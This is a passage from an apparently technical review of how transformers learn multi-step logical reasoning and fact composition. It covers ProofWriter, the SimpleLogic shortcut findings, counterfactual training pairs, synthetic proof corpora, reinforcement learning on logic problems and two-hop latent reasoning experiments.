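ProofWriter, built on a transformer with 11 billion weights, had to produce a proof as well as an answer, and Tafjord and colleagues compared two ways of doing so. In the *all-at-once* method, the network reads the facts, rules and query and writes the answer and the complete proof in one go. In the *iterative* method, the network reads the facts and rules without the query and writes one statement that follows from them by a single rule, along with that rule and the premises it used. A simple program adds the statement to the text and runs the network again, until the network writes "None". The program then looks for the query among the results. This is the forward-chaining loop from the opening section, with a network finding each new conclusion.

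The training examples for the iterative method follow the same pattern. A knowledge base that implies three statements becomes four examples. The network must produce the first statement from the original text, the second when the text also includes the first, the third when it includes the first two, and "None" when it includes all three.

The two methods did about equally well at depths they had trained on. The next table shows results at greater depths for models trained up to depth 3 under the closed-world assumption. A proof counts as correct only if it matches a valid proof exactly.

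| Depth | Answers, all-at-once | Answers, iterative | Proofs, all-at-once | Proofs, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 99.7% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 98.9% | 27.4% | 87.8% |

The all-at-once network often gave the right answer with a wrong proof. At depth 5, a smaller version with 770 million weights got 92.3% of answers right but only 12.4% of proofs. Tafjord and colleagues also asked the large model to confirm each step of its own proofs as a separate question. At depth 5, it produced a correct proof and confirmed every step for only 13.8% of the queries.

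*LAMBADA* (2022) reports a similar mismatch in a language model that wrote a chain of thought for ProofWriter problems. Among 50 depth-5 problems that the model answered correctly, its proof was correct in only 28%. The most common error was an invented fact or rule, which usually led straight to the right answer. The researchers suspected that the data contained correlations the model could exploit.

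The iterative method stays accurate on deeper problems partly because a hand-written loop handles the repetition. The network only has to apply one rule at a time and recognise when nothing new follows, and it did both reliably. On the deeper knowledge bases, the method found exactly the right set of consequences 93.9% of the time, compared with 44.6% for a network that listed them all at once. It has the usual drawback of forward chaining, which is that it derives everything before looking for the query. The growing list of conclusions can also exceed the 512 tokens the network reads.

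### SimpleLogic: the same problems from two generators

Zhang and colleagues designed the SimpleLogic problems so that only the logic could cause difficulty. These are the problems that the hand-set weights solve. Each has 5 to 30 statements, and the adjectives in them come from a list of 150 and carry no meaning. The problems never use "not", and their depth is at most 6.

The problems came from two generators, because more than 99.99% of problems picked uniformly at random would have had 30 statements and 120 rules. *Rule-Priority* chooses how many statements, facts and rules a problem will have, fills in the facts and rules at random, picks a query, and runs forward chaining to find the answer. *Label-Priority* first decides which statements will be true, then arranges all the statements in layers and gives each one above the bottom layer a rule with premises from the layer below that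 have the same truth value. It then adds random rules that don't conflict with these truth values, and the true statements in the bottom layer become the facts. Both generators can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, but they differ in how often they produce each kind.

They drew 560,000 problems from each generator, 80,000 at each depth. They trained BERT on most of each set and tested it on problems from both.

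| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

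(The numbered columns give accuracy in percent at each depth.)

The last row is the clearest sign of a shortcut. The network scored 66.9% at depth 1, where a provable query needs only one round of rules, and did better at depth 6 than at depth 2. Occasional slips in a sound procedure would not produce this pattern. Training on a mixture of both generators brought accuracy on that mixture back to between 95.6% and 99.9%. But when Zhang and colleagues changed Label-Priority slightly, so that statements had more alternative proofs, the same network's accuracy fell to 55.2% at depth 6.

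### Why the number of rules gives away the answer

Adding a Horn rule to a knowledge base can make more statements provable, but it never makes a provable statement unprovable, because the old proof still works. (This does not hold with RuleTaker's "not".) Problems with many rules therefore tend to have provable queries.

A small example has three statements, A, B and C, with A as the only fact and C as the query. There are six possible rules with one premise: A→B, A→C, B→A, B→C, C→A and C→B. Including or omitting each rule gives 64 knowledge bases. C is provable if the knowledge base includes A→C, or both A→B and B→C.

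| Number of rules | Knowledge bases | C is provable in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A program that answers "provable" whenever there are at least three rules gets 48 of the 64 right, or 75%, without reading the rules. If the generator first picks the number of rules, with each number equally likely, very small and very large sets become more common and the same program scores 85%. Rule-Priority picks the number of rules this way. In its data, the query was provable in 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules.

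Zhang and colleagues call such a property a *statistical feature*. More facts also make a query more likely to be provable, and more premises per rule make it less likely. In Rule-Priority problems, Vompa and Tammet found that the answer had a correlation of 0.28 with the number of rules and 0.43 with the number of times the query appears in the problem, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

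How useful a feature is can depend on the generator. Suppose a different generator tosses a coin to decide whether C should be provable, and then picks a matching set of two rules. Counting rules now gives no information. But all six sets that make C provable contain a rule that concludes C, while only three of the nine other sets do, so a program that answers "provable" whenever it finds such a rule is right about 83% of the time. Looking for a rule that concludes the query is also the first step of backward chaining, so a shortcut can't be sharply distinguished from an unfinished inference.

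To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the Rule-Priority data in which half the problems at each rule count up to 80 were provable. At depth 6, the network trained on the original data scored 95.5% on original problems and 88.3% on balanced ones. The researchers argue that only reliance on the rule count can explain this drop. But the balanced problems also seem to be a little harder, because even a network trained on them scored 97.0% on the original problems and 94.4% on the balanced ones. Difficulty might account for about a third of the drop. The transfer results are better evidence that BERT used the rule count. Training on balanced data raised depth-6 accuracy on Label-Priority from 57.3% to 68.1%, though most of the gap between the two datasets remained.

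### Can anyone remove all the features?

Zhang and colleagues argue that removing many features together is infeasible. They balance a feature by generating extra problems and throwing away the surplus. Suppose a fraction *p* of the problems with some property are provable. To keep the same number of these problems but make half of them unprovable, the generator has to produce

1 / (2(1 − *p*))

times as many problems. The more features the property combines, the closer *p* gets to 1 and the faster the cost rises.

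| Property of the problem | Provable | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts, and an average of 2.65 to 2.75 statements per rule | 97.5% | 20 times |
| The same, with exactly 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

(The average counts each fact as a rule with one statement.) Other combinations may be more lopsided, so these figures are lower bounds for this method. Even balancing the number of rules alone, up to 110, would have taken about 56 million problems.

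The argument concerns the demands of one method, but a much less demanding method works for these three features. *To See the Unseen* (2026) describes a generator much like Rule-Priority that chooses a provable query with probability one half. If it makes this choice after the facts and rules are fixed, and every knowledge base contains both provable and unprovable statements, the facts and rules alone can't predict the answer. The number of facts, the number of rules and their average length therefore all lose their predictive value at once. RuleTaker had done something similar by asking a balanced set of questions about each knowledge base.

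The coin toss doesn't remove features that involve the query, such as how often it appears. Balancing by depth can also create new predictive features. Vompa and Tammet found that when experimenters balance unprovable problems by the depth of a backward search, as earlier work did, forward chaining still reaches the closure within a few rounds on most of them, which also helps predict the answer. No dataset can be free of every predictive feature, because whether the query is in the closure is itself a feature, and it is the correct answer. Shortcuts arise when a feature that is easier to compute than the closure predicts the answer well enough for training to settle on it.

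### How far the result reaches

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That is hard to dispute for the network trained on Label-Priority, which failed on one-step proofs. It is less clear for the network trained on Rule-Priority, which scored 99.3% at depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3 on the other generator's problems. This network may have learned something close to the right procedure for short proofs and relied on statistical features for longer ones. But its 95.5% at depth 6 on problems from its own generator greatly overstated its ability at that depth.

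The experiment shows that one way of training produced shortcuts, even though the hand-set weights prove that the same network could have represented a correct solution. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned the procedure. The experiment doesn't show that training always produces shortcuts. The network was small by current standards, it was trained only on problems from one or two random generators, and its only feedback was whether its answer of "true" or "false" was right.

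A network that counts rules would do much worse if it also had to write out the proof steps. Other researchers have added such steps to the training on similar problems. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) adds proofs to SimpleLogic, and the networks in *To See the Unseen* train on written records of forward chaining. ProofWriter's iterative method trains only on single steps. Tafjord and colleagues did not test it on problems from a different generator than the one used in training, as was done with SimpleLogic, but they did test it on RuleTaker's hand-written problems about birds and circuits. It answered 97.0% of those questions correctly, compared with 85.5% for the all-at-once method, even though the all-at-once model had trained on deeper proofs.

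## Training methods that suppress shortcuts

Vompa and Tammet trained a small transformer on Rule-Priority problems and tried to make shortcuts useless by changing the training data, what each part of the network can read, and what the network has to write. With these changes, its accuracy when answering Label-Priority problems directly rose from 56.8% to 85.7%, and to almost 100% once they added enough layers.

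### The network and the test

The network follows the design of Meta's Llama 3 but has only 8 layers and about 2.2 million weights. Its input is symbols instead of English sentences, and each symbol is labeled as a fact, query, premise or conclusion, so the network doesn't have to infer these roles from the text. The basic version uses only attention, without the feed-forward parts.

The training problems had up to 30 statements and a depth of at most 6, with 50,000 problems for each combination of depth and answer. The test problems came mainly from Label-Priority and had up to 60 statements and a depth of up to 12. Doing well on them therefore required generalizing to a different arrangement of rules, larger problems and longer proofs.

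### Four remedies

When experimenters balance unprovable problems by the depth of a backward search, forward chaining tends to end early on them. As a first remedy, Vompa and Tammet defined the depth of an unprovable problem as the last round in which forward chaining adds anything. The worked example without A→E has depth 2 by this definition, because forward chaining adds C, then D, then nothing. With equal numbers of provable and unprovable problems at every depth, the number of rounds no longer predicts the answer.

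The second remedy adds *counterfactual pairs*, which are nearly identical problems with opposite answers. For example, replacing A→E with G→E in the full worked example makes F unprovable, because nothing proves G. The numbers of facts and rules, the length of each rule and the number of times F appears stay the same, so a network that counts rules would give both problems the same answer and get one wrong.

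For a provable Rule-Priority problem, the program that makes the pairs removes rules or facts until the query can no longer be proved, choosing removals that leave long derivations in place where possible. It usually replaces a removed rule with one that has the same conclusion but doesn't restore the proof. For an unprovable problem, it adds a rule that completes a proof of the required depth and removes a different rule whose conclusion is the query.

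If the two problems in every pair had the same number of rules, any correlation between that number and the answer would reverse in the altered problems and vanish in the combined data. The actual pairs come close to this, with a correlation of 0.277 in the original problems, −0.247 in the altered ones and 0.019 in the two together. Some other features keep more of their predictive value. For example, the number of rules that conclude the query still has a correlation of 0.131 with the answer, down from 0.486.

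Vompa and Tammet also give a mathematical reason why such pairs make shortcuts costly. Suppose a network judged each problem by a weighted sum of its surface features, with weights *w*. To separate the scores of two paired problems by at least ε, it would need

‖*w*‖ ≥ ε / ‖Δφ‖,

where Δφ is the difference between their features. The more alike the two problems are, the larger the weights have to be, and training penalises large weights. The argument covers only weighted sums. A transformer might still learn to tell original problems from altered ones and use a different shortcut for each.

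The third remedy, used by Vompa and Tammet, lets every part of the problem draw on every other part, as BERT does. In most current language models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so if C→D comes before A∧B→C, the C in C→D gets no information from the rule that proves it. Vompa and Tammet's network still writes its answer one token at a time.

The fourth remedy, *joint training*, teaches the same network to answer directly and to write out the forward chaining. Each training sequence contains the problem, the direct answer and a solver's record of the conclusions in order, up to the query or the closure. The network has no access to the record when it gives the direct answer, so the record can help only through the shared weights. To write the record, the network has to learn to find rules whose premises hold, and it can use the same weights when it answers directly.

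### What each remedy contributed

The table shows direct answers from the 8-layer network without feed-forward parts, on problems with up to 30 statements and a depth of up to 6. All eight versions used training data balanced by forward depth.

| Remedies added | Rule-Priority (training generator) | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 56.8% |
| Pairs | 55.7% | 58.2% |
| Full visibility | 89.2% | 56.8% |
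| Full visibility, pairs | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Joint training | 92.6% | 66.3% |
| Joint training, pairs | 93.0% | 77.7% |
| Joint training, full visibility | 98.4% | 81.0% |
| All three | 98.4% | 85.7% |

Vompa and Tammet also trained each version with feed-forward parts, which made no consistent difference, and averaged the effect of each remedy over all 16 networks. On Label-Priority, joint training added 18.9 ± 8.4 points and full visibility added 8.4 ± 7.1 (± standard deviation across matched networks). These averages don't show how much the remedies depend on each other. In the table, full visibility adds nothing by itself, but it adds 14.7 points to a network that already has joint training.

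Paired examples added 7.1 ± 3.0 points on Label-Priority with joint training and −0.6 ± 7.8 without it. With pairs but no joint training, three of the four networks learned almost nothing. They scored 54 to 56% even on problems from the training generator, where the same networks had scored 88 to 92% without pairs. This drop barely shows on Label-Priority because the networks trained without pairs had learned shortcuts that didn't transfer, so they scored only 57 to 62% there.

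According to Vompa and Tammet, the shortcuts had been supplying the learning signal. The pairs remove that signal without replacing it, whereas joint training supplies a new one by using the written records to correct the network at every inference.

The pairs also double the training data, which could have explained their benefit. Vompa and Tammet therefore kept the total the same by halving the number of original problems and adding a pair for each. With the other two remedies in place, average accuracy on Label-Priority over three runs was 76.9% without pairs and 85.1% with them.

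BERT, with none of these remedies, averaged about 88% on Label-Priority in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but that score isn't comparable with the small network's because BERT is much larger and its unprovable test problems had not been balanced by forward depth. The evidence for the remedies comes from comparing versions of the same small network.

### More layers

Even with every remedy, the 8-layer network did better when it wrote out its steps. Adding layers closed this gap for problems as deep as those in training. The next table shows accuracy on Label-Priority problems with up to 30 statements.

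| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Written steps, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written steps, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 48 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

In networks with 48 or more layers, accuracy without written steps stayed within one percentage point of accuracy with them at every depth up to 6. Written steps still helped on deeper problems but didn't always lead to the right answer. On Label-Priority problems with up to 60 statements and a depth of 7 to 12, the 128-layer network scored 83.0% with written steps and 78.0% without.

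Extra layers helped only with joint training. Without it, networks with 16 and 32 layers scored 53.9% and 61.6% at depths up to 6, below the 8-layer network's 65.6%. Joint training also needs enough layers. In a 4-layer network, it added 15 points on Label-Priority problems of depth 2 but only 3 at depth 6. Quadrupling the number of attention heads in the 8-layer network raised its score from 85.7% to 90.6%, while training it four times as long raised it only to 87.2%.

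Forward chaining repeats the same step in every round, which suggests using one layer repeatedly instead of eight different ones. Vompa and Tammet tried this with feed-forward parts included. On Label-Priority problems of depth up to 6, a single layer applied eight times scored 95.9%, while eight separate layers scored 89.1%. Both designs scored 63.4% at greater depths, so reusing the layer did not help on problems deeper than those in training.

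The 48-layer network passes the out-of-distribution test that BERT failed, at least up to depth 6, and probing such networks reveals traces of intermediate facts. This is good evidence that the network doesn't rely on the simple shortcuts in Rule-Priority data, but it comes from a toy model on synthetic logic, with the role of every symbol given in advance. Making the pairs requires a solver and problems that a program can alter, which ordinary text doesn't provide. Full visibility is also hard to adapt to conversations with several turns. Training was delicate too, since accuracy stayed near 50% when Vompa and Tammet stopped penalising large weights in the normalisation steps between layers.

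They also gave the problems to general language models with about 30 billion weights. On Label-Priority, these models did no better than chance from depth 2 onward when they had to answer directly. Alibaba's Qwen 3 stayed above 90% accuracy when it could write out its steps. For models of this kind, researchers have mostly tried to improve the written steps.

### Training larger models on generated proofs

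In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (2024), Morishita, Morio and colleagues trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on 100,000 computer-generated proofs. Each example gives facts and a hypothesis, and the model learns to write the logical steps and then the verdict. The corpus, FLD×2, has about 50 rules of inference. Many go beyond Horn rules, such as inferring "if not B then not A" from "if A then B". FLD×2 extends FLD, which has 13 basic rules and was introduced in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023).

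Two features of FLD×2 discourage shortcuts. The facts are random combinations of words from a vocabulary of about 100,000, so the model can't rely on world knowledge. The problems also include *distractors*, statements that almost permit an inference but lack a necessary part. For example, given the rule A∧B→C and only A, the model has to learn not to conclude C. Distractors serve much the same purpose as counterfactual pairs, because in both a small omission changes what follows.

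Morishita and colleagues tested the models on 31 benchmarks, none of which came from the training corpora. They also trained the same models on FLD, RuleTaker and PARARULE-Plus, a corpus similar to RuleTaker. These are the results for the 70-billion-weight model.

| Extra training | Logic | Maths | Code | Average of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 60.0 | 46.2 | 60.0 |
| PARARULE-Plus | 57.7 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 60.4 |
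| RuleTaker | 61.4 | 62.1 | 50.8 | 62.7 |
| FLD | 65.7 | 63.6 | 52.0 | 64.2 |
| FLD×2 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 52.4 | 64.4 |

The gains from training on FLD×2 transferred to problems of another form, and even to abduction (the search for explanations), where accuracy on one benchmark rose from 84.0% to 95.7%. Training on PARARULE-Plus, another collection of logic problems, barely improved the logic score, so practice with logic problems in general does not explain the gain from FLD×2. On code, however, PARARULE-Plus produced about half the gain of FLD×2, so some of that improvement may have little to do with better logic.

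In the 8-billion-weight model, FLD×2 raised the logic score from 42.8 to 52.2. Leaving out the distractors reduced the score most, to 49.9, but preserved about three quarters of the gain. Using only two rules of inference reduced it to 50.4. Shrinking the vocabulary to 100 words didn't change the logic score but slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks.

Training on the invented facts left the models worse overall than they were without it, unless Morishita and colleagues used a method that kept the weights close to their original values. They suspect that the invented facts displaced real knowledge. Their benchmarks score answers, so the gains don't show whether the models also wrote valid proofs.

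### Reinforcement learning on logic problems

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it doesn't need proofs to imitate. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaleLogic, a collection of logic problems built for this kind of training. Each problem lists several candidate conclusions, only one of which is provable. The generator builds a separate proof of the same depth for each candidate, then breaks all but one of the proofs by removing or changing a single fact or rule in each. The wrong candidates therefore look much like the right one, as in a counterfactual pair.

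Wang and colleagues measured how many training steps a model needed to reach 90% accuracy. Within the range of depths they tested, the number of steps *T* grew with proof depth *D* as

*T* ∝ *D*<sup>γ</sup>.

For rules with one premise, γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed. γ rose as the researchers added "and", "not", "or" and rules about "anyone", reaching 2.60 for the full set, where doubling the depth took about six times as much training. They conclude that the failures of language models on long chains are not fundamental to the architecture, which agrees with the theory of written steps.

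Training on ScaleLogic also improved results on other kinds of problems. Training on its richest logic raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning by up to 10.66 points. The simpler logics produced smaller gains that levelled off early.

ScaleLogic rewards only the final choice, not the derivation. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) introduces PROOF-R1, which also uses a solver to check individual steps. A model trained this way on one set of logic problems was tested on FOLIO, a different set written in more natural English. Its accuracy rose only from 88.89% to 90.85%, but its score for valid steps rose from 64.46 to 82.58, and its score for applying the stated rules correctly rose from 38.87 to 59.70. Before this training, the model already got most answers right with much weaker proofs, so testing answers alone would have missed most of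 the improvement.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may only make the model produce more reliably solutions that it could already find occasionally. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

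1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has about a 72% chance of solving it within 128 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt from 1% to 90%, first-attempt accuracy improves greatly, although the original model could already find the solution.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt at mathematics, programming and visual problems. When both were given many attempts, however, the original models solved more problems than the trained ones. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions did add new ways of reasoning.

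Pass@k is a poor measure of reasoning on yes-or-no problems, because guessing gets almost any of them right within ten attempts. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this weakness by counting an attempt as correct only if every written step was also right. The researchers trained a model with 107 million weights on generated stories with up to four relevant events, then applied reinforcement learning. In the deductive problems, the model had to follow these events forward, for example to work out who ends up with a ball that Alice owned at the start. Such problems also require the model to derive each new state from the one before, although they aren't Horn-rule problems.

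On deduction, reinforcement learning raised both first-attempt accuracy and pass@128, so the model could solve problems it had previously failed in 128 attempts. The gain was about 50 to 70% as large on combinations of depth and complexity that the reinforcement learning had not covered. But performance on abduction, which here meant recovering a missing event or fact, got significantly worse outside the range of the reinforcement learning under 6 of the 10 training mixtures that Zhu and colleagues tested.

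Vompa and Tammet got no such benefit on Horn rules. They continued training their best networks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens the better ones. Accuracy on problems from other generators did not meaningfully improve, even when they also rewarded individual correct steps. A second method, FlowRL, made the networks miss more valid inferences as depth increased. Vompa and Tammet suggest that GRPO also strengthens inconsistent reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

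What each model could do before reinforcement learning may explain much of the difference. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities on problems a model can already solve, but may produce new ones near the limit of its ability. Zhu and colleagues' model had seen only short, simple stories before reinforcement learning. The networks in the Horn-rule experiment already solved about 99.7% of problems like those in their training data when they wrote out their steps. If all eight attempts at a problem reach the right answer, a reward based only on the answer is the same for each, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from.

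## Chaining facts that are stored in the model's weights

In the logic problems described so far, the prompt stated every fact and rule that the proof needed. Language models also learn facts during training, and many questions require them to combine two of these. For example, to answer where the writer of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born, a model needs the facts that John Boyne wrote the novel and that he was born in Dublin. Neither fact is in the prompt, so both have to come from the weights.

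To answer without writing any intermediate steps, the network has to retrieve "John Boyne" in its earlier layers and use it to retrieve "Dublin" in its later layers. Researchers call Boyne the *bridge entity*, meaning that he links the two facts but doesn't appear in the question. If the model first writes "The author is John Boyne", the name becomes part of the text, and the rest is no harder than a one-step question about Boyne.

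### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues reported that GPT-3 models often got a two-step question wrong even when they correctly answered the two one-step questions that make it up. Their *compositionality gap* is the share of two-step questions a model gets wrong, out of those where it gets both steps right.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models on four tasks. The models had to give the birth year of a book's author, the capital of the country where a park lies, the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, and the result of adding 100 to a number and doubling the sum.

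| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. The instruction-tuned Llama with 405 billion parameters had at least as large a gap as the 70-billion-parameter version. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, which helped o4-mini much more than DeepSeek-R1.

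The gap is only a rough measure of chaining. In the main test, the prompt showed ten pairs of inputs and answers instead of stating the question, so a model could also fail by misjudging what the pairs had in common. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model chained two facts, because the training text may have stated the answer outright. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, note that memorised answers can explain most, but not all, of models' success at answering real-world questions directly. To rule out memorised answers, experimenters train models on invented facts.

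### Composition appears long after memorisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented a world of 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity had 20 relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which gave 40,000 *atomic facts*. Two atomic facts that share a bridge entity *b* imply an *inferred fact*:

(*h*, *r*₁, *b*) ∧ (*b*, *r*₂, *t*) → (*h*, *r*₁, *r*₂, *t*).

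In the opening example, *h* is the novel, *r*₁ is "author", *b* is Boyne, *r*₂ is "birthplace" and *t* is Dublin. An 8-layer transformer, trained from scratch, received *h*, *r*₁ and *r*₂ and had to output *t* directly. It had to learn the rule from examples alone.

The researchers split the atomic facts into groups of 95% and 5%. They trained the model on every atomic fact, but only on inferred facts from the larger group.

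| Group | Atomic facts in training | Inferred facts in training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38,000 | 273,600 | Other inferred facts from this group |
| 5% | 2,000 | None | Inferred facts from this group |

The network fitted the training data with over 99% accuracy after about 14,000 optimisation steps. Until then, it had never scored above 9.2% on new inferred facts from the larger group. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and the score approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. On the smaller group, the score was still zero after 2 million steps, although the network had learned the atomic facts.

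The delay depends on the ratio of inferred to atomic facts in training, which was 7.2 in this run. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on the larger group before it had finished fitting the training data. But each fact in that group leads to only about 19 others, so the training data already contained about 95% of the group's inferred facts. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed changed nothing important. Larger networks needed fewer steps but did not generalise any further, and no ratio helped with the smaller group.

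### Why the second step fails

Wang and colleagues traced which internal states affected the answer and found that the trained network did two lookups in sequence. Its layers up to the fifth used *h* and *r*₁ to retrieve the bridge entity, and the layers above used the bridge entity and *r*₂ to retrieve the answer. Such a network needs a second copy, in its upper layers, of every fact used as a second step.

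This method stores at most two copies of each atomic fact, or 80,000 in total, whereas memorising everything would mean storing 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 inferred ones. Training penalises large weights, so it gradually moves the network towards the method that stores less. A higher ratio of inferred to atomic facts means more to memorise but leaves the limit of 80,000 unchanged, which would explain why it shortens the delay. Consistent with this explanation, Wang and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty made grokking faster.

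Facts in the smaller group never served as the second step of a training example, so copying them into the upper layers would not have reduced the training loss. When tested on these facts, the network still had the right bridge entity at layer 5 but failed on the second lookup.

A different task supports this account. Wang and colleagues trained a network on the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and on comparisons between them. It again generalised only after long training, but this time it also succeeded on facts that no training comparison had used. The question names both entities, so the network can look up both ages together in its lower layers and compare them in its upper layers, without needing a second copy of any fact. Comparison and composition both apply one rule to two stored facts, so proof depth doesn't explain why composition is harder. In composition, the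 network can't look up the second fact until it has retrieved the first.

If the missing copies are the problem, using the same layers twice should solve it, because every fact is then available for both lookups. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same kind of invented world in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. A four-layer block learned to combine facts from the smaller group after about 7,000 passes through the training data when applied twice, and after about 2,000 when applied four times. An ordinary four-layer network with the same number of weights failed completely, and so did an ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation per answer as the block applied twice. A lack of weights or depth therefore can't explain the failure.

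Applying the block more times during testing let the networks answer questions with more steps than any in training, but too many repetitions made their answers worse. Vompa and Tammet had reused a layer eight times and found no such gain on deeper Horn problems.

### Invented facts in larger language models

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question that requires combining the two facts, answered both directly and with written steps. For the other 243, the two facts appeared only separately, each in 30 wordings.

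On two-step questions about those 243 pairs, the models did well when they wrote out the steps but no better than chance when they answered directly. Llama and Qwen 2.5 assigned the correct answer about the same probability as an answer picked at random from the other questions. This fits the results from small networks, because the 243 pairs had never appeared in a two-step example.

A follow-up experiment by Balesni and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the explanation from missing copies. They trained the first fact of each pair into Llama's early layers and the second into its middle layers, so that the two lookups could happen in the right order, but direct answers did not improve. They also point out that if storage order were the only problem, about half the pairs should be in the right order by chance.

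They suggest that the bridge entity takes a different form in each lookup. The internal numbers that lead a model to write "Hay" as an answer may not be the ones that its later layers recognise as "Hay" in a question. Reusing layers could solve this problem too, because the same layers would take their own output as input. The success of looped networks therefore doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly right.

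Llama did sometimes answer directly. It scored above zero when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For instance, it learned that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then had to name the creator of her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-step questions directly. No existing text mentioned these fictional people, so memorised answers can't explain the result.

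Balesni and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that the fact about Scala's creator often appeared in ordinary text as the second step of a longer statement, so the model already had a copy of it in its later layers.

### Training data made for composition

Real knowledge bases contain few inferred facts. 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of questions based on Wikipedia, has only about one for every two atomic facts. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) used a language model to write more facts and questions, some of them factually wrong. This raised the ratio of inferred to atomic facts to 8 for comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, and to 6.25 for composition questions. They then trained a small GPT-2-style network from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps.

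| Questions | Original data, facts new to combination | Enlarged data, facts used in other combinations | Enlarged data, facts new to combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 59% | 100% | 96% |
| Composition | 3% | 93% | 7% |

Accuracy at composing facts that the network had never combined before rose only from 3% to 7%, and the paper's headline figure of 95 to 100% does not apply to this task. The split between comparison and composition is the same as in the invented world.

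*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. A network could recall single facts with 97% accuracy but correctly answer only about 1% of questions such as when a person's friend was born. Networks with up to 774 million weights did no better.

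Karmim and colleagues then added statements about some of the people to the training data, in nine combinations of formats. The best combination raised direct accuracy on two-step questions about those people to 76%, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2% in all nine. Two-step statements that named the bridge person had no effect on their own, while statements in ordinary English that left the name out raised accuracy to 54%. Text that spells out both steps evidently doesn't teach a network to do them without writing them out. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed near 1% even for the people in the added statements.

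Karmim and colleagues say that the networks learned associations specific to certain people instead of a reusable rule, and that direct composition requires exposure to combined facts in pretraining. Their experiment doesn't show which fact needs that exposure, because the friends and enemies of people left out of the added statements were all left out too. Llama's success with programming languages suggests that exposure of the second fact may be enough.

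The networks trained from scratch in these experiments all have fewer than a billion weights, and the larger models date from 2024 and 2025, so it is uncertain how often the newest models can combine two separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning. Balesni and colleagues see signs that the gap between answering directly and reasoning in writing first narrows as models grow, but they tested real-world facts, for which memorisation is hard to rule out.
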